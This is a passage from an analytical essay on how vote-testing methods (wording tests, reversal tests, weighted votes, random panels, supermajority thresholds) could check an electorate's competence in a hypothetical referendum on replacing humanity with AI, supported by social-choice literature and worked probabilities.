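An answer can also be surprisingly popular because people keep quiet about it. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts to make forecasts about digital minds (computers with experiences of their own) and to predict one another's answers. On a question about timing, AI research and policy experts predicted that the median answer in their group would be 32%, but it was 50%. Many of them may have had private knowledge that they thought was rare, but it seems at least as likely that they don't discuss the subject much, or that they think their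 colleagues are more sceptical than they are. If supporters of replacement hide their opinion because it sounds monstrous, "yes" will get more votes than people predict, even if it is the wrong answer.

Testers would also have to collect the predictions before anyone published a poll. Once people had all seen that 90% opposed replacement, they would all predict about 90%, and neither answer could be more popular than predicted. Campaigners could also cheat by predicting a low vote for the side they want to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people according to a formula that rewards honest answers, but a few dollars may not matter much to someone who thinks the future of humanity is at stake.

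### Two wordings of one question

Testers can sometimes show that a majority is wrong without knowing the right answer. They ask one random half of a sample "Should AI replace humanity?" and the other half "Should humanity refuse to be replaced by AI?" A yes to the first question means the same as a no to the second. If most people in each half vote yes, one of the two majorities must be wrong, so average competence is below one half under at least one wording.

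A majority could easily say yes both to replacing humanity with AI and to keeping humanity, if each were put as a separate question. Suppose that one person in five says yes to either question, and the others oppose replacement by 55% to 45%. The question about replacing humanity then gets 56% yes votes, and the question about keeping it gets 64%. If replacement would be wrong, competence is 44% under the first wording and 64% under the second. If it would be right, competence is 56% under the first and 36% under the second. The test proves that one wording would lead a large electorate to the wrong choice, but it doesn't show which wording.

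With 1,000 people in each half, both majorities should be above about 53% before anyone concludes much, because smaller ones could be due to chance. The two questions also have to be equivalent. "Should AI replace humanity?" and "Should AI govern in place of humans?" are not equivalent, because a person can consistently support one and oppose the other.

Voters could be asked the same question in two different wordings. If they give the same answer to both, that answer may still be wrong, because a firmly held prejudice would survive a change of wording. But if their answers differ, the test is useful because it shows that whoever writes the ballot could decide the result by choosing the wording.

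### Reversing the proposal

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a way to look for status quo bias, which is an unjustified preference for things as they are. Its main example is human intelligence. If someone thinks that raising intelligence would be bad and that lowering it would also be bad, they believe it happens to be at or near the best possible level. That would be quite a coincidence, so they should explain why they believe it. If they can't, it is reasonable to suspect status quo bias.

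For a replacement vote, testers could ask a random half of a sample about the real proposal and the other half about its reverse. In the reverse, artificial beings already live good lives on Earth, and the proposal is to let them die out gently and put humans in their place. If 90% of the first half reject the real proposal and 80% of the second half reject the reverse, then probably at least 70% of people would reject both if asked, which means their answer depends on who is already there.

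Bostrom and Ord accept that there can be good reasons to reject a change in both directions, such as the cost and risk of the change itself. An especially good reason to reject replacement is that a person may think it wrong to end any existing community, human or artificial. A third question could help to separate these explanations: if humans and artificial beings would have equally good lives on an empty planet, which should live there? Someone who still chooses humans has a motive beyond defending the status quo, perhaps an attachment to humanity. The reversal test can't show whether that attachment is a mistake.

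The test also checks only for a bias towards voting no, so it would miss an electorate that wrongly voted yes because it was tired of humanity or had been swayed by skilled persuasion.

### Facts and values

A replacement vote depends on factual questions, such as whether AI systems would have experiences and whether people would suffer during the change. It also depends on moral ones, such as how much the lives of future artificial beings matter compared with the survival of humanity. The tests could reveal different things about each:

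| Test | Assumption it needs | Factual parts | Moral parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer questions | The reference class is similar enough | How often majorities are wrong about similar facts | Very little, without an agreed answer key |
| Better-informed voters | Knowledge moves people towards the truth | Which way ignorance pushes the vote | Whether a moral opinion depends on a factual mistake |
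| Surprisingly popular answers | Each answer gets more votes when it is correct | Whether a minority knows something | Perhaps a neglected argument, or just a hidden opinion |
| Mulligan's procedure | A unanimous vote is more likely right than wrong | Whose judgment has been best on past questions | Who tends to agree with whom |
| Two wordings | The wordings are equivalent | That one majority is wrong | The same |
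| Reversal test | There is no good reason to reject both changes | Little | Whether a no vote reflects status quo bias |

Better evidence about the facts can't make up for complete uncertainty about the values. Suppose that the vote depends on one factual judgment and one moral judgment, and that getting exactly one of them wrong produces the wrong vote, while two errors cancel. If the majority is right about the fact with probability f and about the moral question with probability m, and the errors are independent, it votes correctly with probability

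f × m + (1 − f) × (1 − m).

When m is one half, the majority's chance of voting correctly is one half whatever f is, so raising f from 60% to 99% through testing would not change it. With m at 80%, the same improvement would raise that chance from 56% to about 79%. Most tests that can be scored against a right answer work best on the facts, so how much they could help depends largely on m, which they can hardly measure.

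## Voting rules when nobody knows which side of one half voters are on

If everyone knew that an electorate's average competence was below one half, the best rule would be to enact whichever option lost. With 10,001 voters who are each right 49% of the time, the losing option is right 97.7% of the time.

But tests may leave it unclear whether average competence is above or below one half, and the votes can't show which it is. If w is again the probability that it is above one half, the minority in a huge electorate is right with probability about 1 − w, so reversing the result helps only if w is below one half. If w is 80%, reversing the result lowers the chance of the right decision from about 80% to about 20%.

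Reversal also fails if voters expect it. Suppose competence is 40% and the government announces that it will enact the losing option. A person who wants yes to win now has a reason to vote no. If everyone switches, 60% of the ballots are correct, so the government enacts the wrong option, as it would have under ordinary majority rule. If a share s of voters switch, the share of correct ballots is 0.4 + 0.2s, so reversal works only if fewer than half switch. The government could keep its plan secret, but it would then be lying to people about what their votes did, and reversal would probably work only once.

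### Counting some votes negatively

A more selective rule would reverse only the votes of people who are usually wrong. If a voter of competence p votes yes, the odds that yes is correct are multiplied by p/(1 − p), because this vote has probability p if yes is correct and 1 − p if it isn't. With independent voters these factors multiply, so their logarithms add. Weighting each vote by ln(p/(1 − p)), as in Paroush's proof, is therefore best if yes and no seemed equally likely to be correct beforehand. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, in *Are Two Better than One?*, credit this result to Nitzan and Paroush, and to Shapley and Grofman.

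A voter who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who guesses at random gets zero. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan consider only voters above one half, but the formula also works below it. A voter who is right 40% of the time gets −0.41 and one who is right 20% of the time gets −1.39, so a yes from the 20% voter is as strong a reason to choose no as a no from the 80% voter. For Owen and colleagues' three voters with competences of 0.72, 0.72 and 0, a simple majority is right about 52% of the time. The weighted rule is always right because it chooses the opposite of the third voter's choice, which is always wrong.

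These weights require someone to know each voter's competence. Feld and Grofman (1984), in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, point out that people often don't know this, and that weighting votes is often impractical even when they do. A small mistake near one half can also change the sign of the weight. If testers rate a voter of 52% at 48%, the weight is −0.08 when it should be +0.08. This hardly matters for one voter, but the same mistake about millions of voters would reverse the result.

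If all voters share the same unknown competence, weighting can't help. Everyone gets the same weight, and the only choice left is whether that weight should be positive or negative, which again depends on whether w is above one half. Anyone who learned that their vote would count negatively could vote the other way.

### When a few people do better than millions

Choosing one voter at random to make the decision can beat a majority vote, as in Dietrich and Spiekermann's example of easy and difficult problems. Feld and Grofman note that this procedure is right with a probability equal to the group's average competence. Suppose that competence is a with probability w and b otherwise, where a is above one half and b is below it. A random voter is then right with probability

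wa + (1 − w)b,

while a huge electorate is right with probability w. The random voter does better if (1 − w)b is greater than w(1 − a), which means that the chance of being right when most people are wrong exceeds the chance of being wrong when most people are right.

The table gives the chance of a correct decision in two examples:

| Number of voters | w = 50%, competence 90% or 45% | w = 80%, competence 55% or 20% |
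|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 48% |
| 5 | 69.9% | 48.6% |
| 11 | 68.3% | 50.9% |
| 101 | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| 1,001 | 50.0% | 79.9% |
| Very many | 50% | 80% |

In the first example, five is close to the best group size. Five voters are almost always right when competence is 90%, and still have a 41% chance of being right when it is 45%. In the second example, competence is slightly above one half most of the time. Small groups gain little from this, so a large electorate is much better.

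The first example resembles the groups in Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos (2015), *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*. The paper studies committees that face both easy questions, on which members do better than chance, and hard ones, on which they do worse. Moderate-sized committees often did best overall, even when members were picked at random. According to the paper, this happens when easy questions are more common than hard ones and accuracy on easy questions is further above chance than accuracy on hard questions is below it.

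To see how common this is, Galesic (2017), in *Social learning strategies Collective problem solving*, used earlier data on accuracy in four fields:

| Field | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | 88% | 34% |
| Medicine | 81% | 41% |
| Economics | 86% | 43% |
| General knowledge | 86% | 38% |

In all four, accuracy is further from one half on the easy questions. How much a small group gains depends on how many questions are easy. If 60% are easy, the share Galesic uses as an illustration, one economist is right 69% of the time, a group of five 73%, and a huge group 60%. If 90% are easy, the best group has eleven members and is right 93% of the time, only three points better than a huge group.

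The first half of the condition is enough to ensure that a group of some limited size is right more often than a huge electorate, for the same reason that accuracy rose and then fell in Chen and colleagues' simulation. But the best size may be one person. If 51% of questions are easy, and each voter is right 99% of the time on those and 2% of the time on the rest, one person is right 51.5% of the time and a majority of three is right 51.0% of the time.

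Kao and Couzin (2014), in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, found the same thing in a model of animal groups. In one version, good conditions raise every animal's reliability and bad conditions lower it by the same amount. If bad conditions push reliability below one half, a huge group is right as often as conditions are good. A small group can do better because a few members picked from a mostly wrong population may still happen to be mostly right.

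When total study time is fixed, each member of a smaller group can also study for longer. Arrhenius and Markström compare giving all the time to one person with dividing it among several. Suppose that competence starts at 50% and rises by ten points with each month of study. One person who studies for three months reaches 80%. Three people who study for one month each reach 60%, and their majority is right only 65% of the time. Arrhenius and Markström show that, in a model like this, the three would have to learn more than twice as fast to do better than one person. But if the available evidence is misleading, more study could lower competence.

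According to the Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic works, groups of about five to seven tend to do best, but Galesic doesn't think this is a reason to abandon referendums. Political choices often have no right answer, and everyone's opinion about the country's direction should count. A vote on replacement may have a right answer, but it would still be hard to justify letting five people decide whether to replace humanity. The chance variation that helps a small group when most people are wrong can also hurt it when most people are right. If 60% of people oppose replacement, a majority of five people picked at random will approve it 32% of the time.

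A random panel would be safer if its only power were to block a yes vote by the electorate, so that replacement needed the approval of both. Suppose that each voter has a 45% chance of being right when no is correct and a 90% chance when yes is correct. The electorate would then approve replacement in both cases. A panel of five would block 41% of the wrong approvals and less than 1% of the correct ones.

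### Requiring more than half the votes

Many institutions make some decisions harder to approve than others. For example, overriding a US president's veto requires a two-thirds vote in each house of Congress. In a replacement vote, let the threshold t be the share of yes votes required for approval.

When no is correct, everyone who votes yes is wrong, so the expected yes share is one minus average competence. If yes needs a share t of the votes to pass, a large electorate will therefore almost certainly block a wrong yes when average competence, given that no is correct, is above 1 − t. With a two-thirds threshold, competence only has to be above one third. For example, if 10,001 voters have an average competence of 40%, the expected yes vote is about 6,001, and yes needs 6,668. The chance of reaching 6,668 is far below one in a billion, whereas under simple majority rule the wrong yes would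 almost certainly pass.

The drawback is that a correct yes now needs competence above t. Fey (2001) proved the general version, in which voters can differ in competence, in *A Note on the Condorcet Jury Theorem with Supermajority Voting Rules*. A large enough group almost certainly chooses correctly if its average competence is above the threshold, and almost certainly fails to if the average is below it. Convergence is slow close to the threshold. Fey calculates that 100 voters who are each right 67.3% of the time reach a correct two-thirds majority only 57.5% of the time, which is worse than one of them would do alone.

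The table shows what happens to proposals put to 10,001 voters whose competence is the same whichever answer is correct:

| Competence | Wrong yes, simple majority | Wrong yes, two thirds | Correct yes, simple majority | Correct yes, two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 40% | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 60% | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| 70% | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |

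If these voters' average competence is between one third and two thirds, the result is always no, whether or not that is the right answer. The higher threshold causes this without improving the voters' judgment, and it gives no protection against an electorate whose average competence is below one third.

A threshold other than one half can work better than simple majority rule when voters respond to the truth but lean towards one answer. Suppose that, because of skilful persuasion, 55% would vote yes if replacement were bad and 75% if it were good. Simple majority rule would approve replacement in both cases, while a two-thirds rule would give the right result in both. With a large electorate, any threshold between the two vote shares works. For Cato's voters, 30% of whom choose policy L when it is correct and 10% when it isn't, the right threshold for L would be about 20%. However, nobody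 would know these shares before a vote on replacement, and if yes gets more votes when it is wrong than when it is right, no threshold for approval gives the right result in both cases.

### Whether a big majority is better evidence

List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, objects to defending special majorities by comparing them with the standard of proof in a criminal trial, as people often do. In Condorcet's original model, if every voter has the same competence above one half, each yes vote cancels a no vote, so only the difference between them matters, not the percentage. A vote of 507 to 493 is therefore stronger evidence than a vote of 12 to 0. Suppose that competence is 60%, the prior probability that yes is correct is one in a thousand, and the group wants to be 99% sure. List calculates that a lead of 29 votes is enough, which in an electorate of a million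 is barely more than half.

List's argument is correct for that model, but it assumes certainty that competence is above one half. If w is only 80%, no lead can make an undecided observer more than 80% sure, so a group that requires 99% certainty could never approve anything based on the votes alone.

A larger majority can be better evidence if extreme incompetence is hard to believe. For example, an observer might think that a competence of 60% is twice as likely as 40%, but that 90% is nine times as likely as 10%. If this observer started out undecided, a 60% yes vote from a huge electorate should make them 67% sure that yes is correct, and a 90% yes vote should make them 90% sure. Goodin and Estlund's suggestion about lopsided results relies on this reasoning, which is weaker in cases like their Gulf of Tonkin example.

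Percentages also matter if competence depends on which answer is correct. List finds that the lead alone is then not enough to judge the evidence. In the persuasion example, the yes vote is 55% if replacement is bad and 75% if it is good. A yes vote of 60% is therefore evidence against replacement, even though it is a large majority. Only a yes vote above about 65.5% is evidence for replacement.

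### If yes is final and no is not

A high threshold may be worth having even if it produces no better evidence, because one of the two possible mistakes is worse than the other. *Special Majorities Rationalized* (Goodin and List, 2003) argues that special majorities usually favour the status quo and that this bias needs a justification. In criminal trials, the justification is that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. In a replacement vote, it would be that a wrong yes is final, while people who wrongly vote no can vote again.

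The choice between simple majority and a two-thirds rule depends on how much worse a wrong yes is than a wrong no, and on how likely replacement is to be right. Suppose there is an 80% chance that average competence is 60% and a 20% chance that it is 40%. Simple majority rule then has a one in five chance of error, whichever answer is correct. A two-thirds rule always produces a no, even when replacement is right. If yes and no are equally likely to be correct before the vote, the two-thirds rule has the lower expected loss when a wrong yes is more than four times as bad as a wrong no. Someone who starts out thinking there is only a 10% chance that replacement is right should prefer the two-thirds rule even if a wrong yes is half as bad as a wrong no.

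A wrong yes would destroy the whole human future, while a wrong no might waste only the years until people changed their minds, so a ratio well above four seems plausible. In Fey's theorem, failing to reach a decision is as bad as reaching a wrong one, but Fey acknowledges that a wrong decision may be worse and that this would change the best threshold.

Repeated votes also weaken the protection, because supporters of replacement need to win only once. If misleading circumstances give each vote an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving replacement, the chance that at least one of twenty votes does so is 88%. Requiring approval in two consecutive votes lowers the chance of a wrong decision over the same twenty votes to 16%. The gap between the two votes would have to be long enough for the circumstances to change, since a false belief that lasts for decades could lead voters to approve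 replacement both times.

Voters may also behave differently when they can postpone a decision. In *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, Messner and Polborn (2012) analyse a project that a group can carry out now or reconsider later. They find that the best rule is a supermajority. But individual voters may become less cautious under such a rule, possibly because those who expect a later proposal to fail have less to gain by waiting. The group may then approve a project at once that it would have postponed under simple majority rule. A high threshold for replacing humanity could similarly lead unsure but sympathetic voters to vote yes now rather than wait.

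### If refusing is the costly mistake

The case for protecting no is weaker if Shiller is right about how good artificial lives could be, because every year of delay would then mean a year without those lives. If voters rejected replacement because of an attachment to humanity that never faded, voting again wouldn't help, and a wrong no could last as long as a wrong yes. A wrong no could also become irreversible, for instance if a war destroyed the technology before the next vote.

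If H is the harm of wrongly approving replacement and h is the harm of wrongly refusing it, a group should approve only when the probability that approval is correct is above H/(H + h). When wrongly approving is 99 times as bad as wrongly refusing, that probability has to be above 99%. When wrongly refusing is nine times as bad as wrongly approving, the probability only has to be above 10%, and refusing should require a special majority.

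Goodin and List also describe a symmetrical rule, under which the group makes no decision unless one option wins a special majority. The rule formally treats both options alike, but in a replacement vote, making no decision would leave humanity in place, so the effect would be much the same as setting a high threshold for yes. The question would be easier to reopen after no decision than after a formal refusal, though, and in the meantime the group could do research or run small, reversible trials.

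Someone has to decide which option wins when neither has enough support. The same electorate could vote on that first, but if its average competence is below one half on replacement, it may also be below one half on which mistake would be worse.
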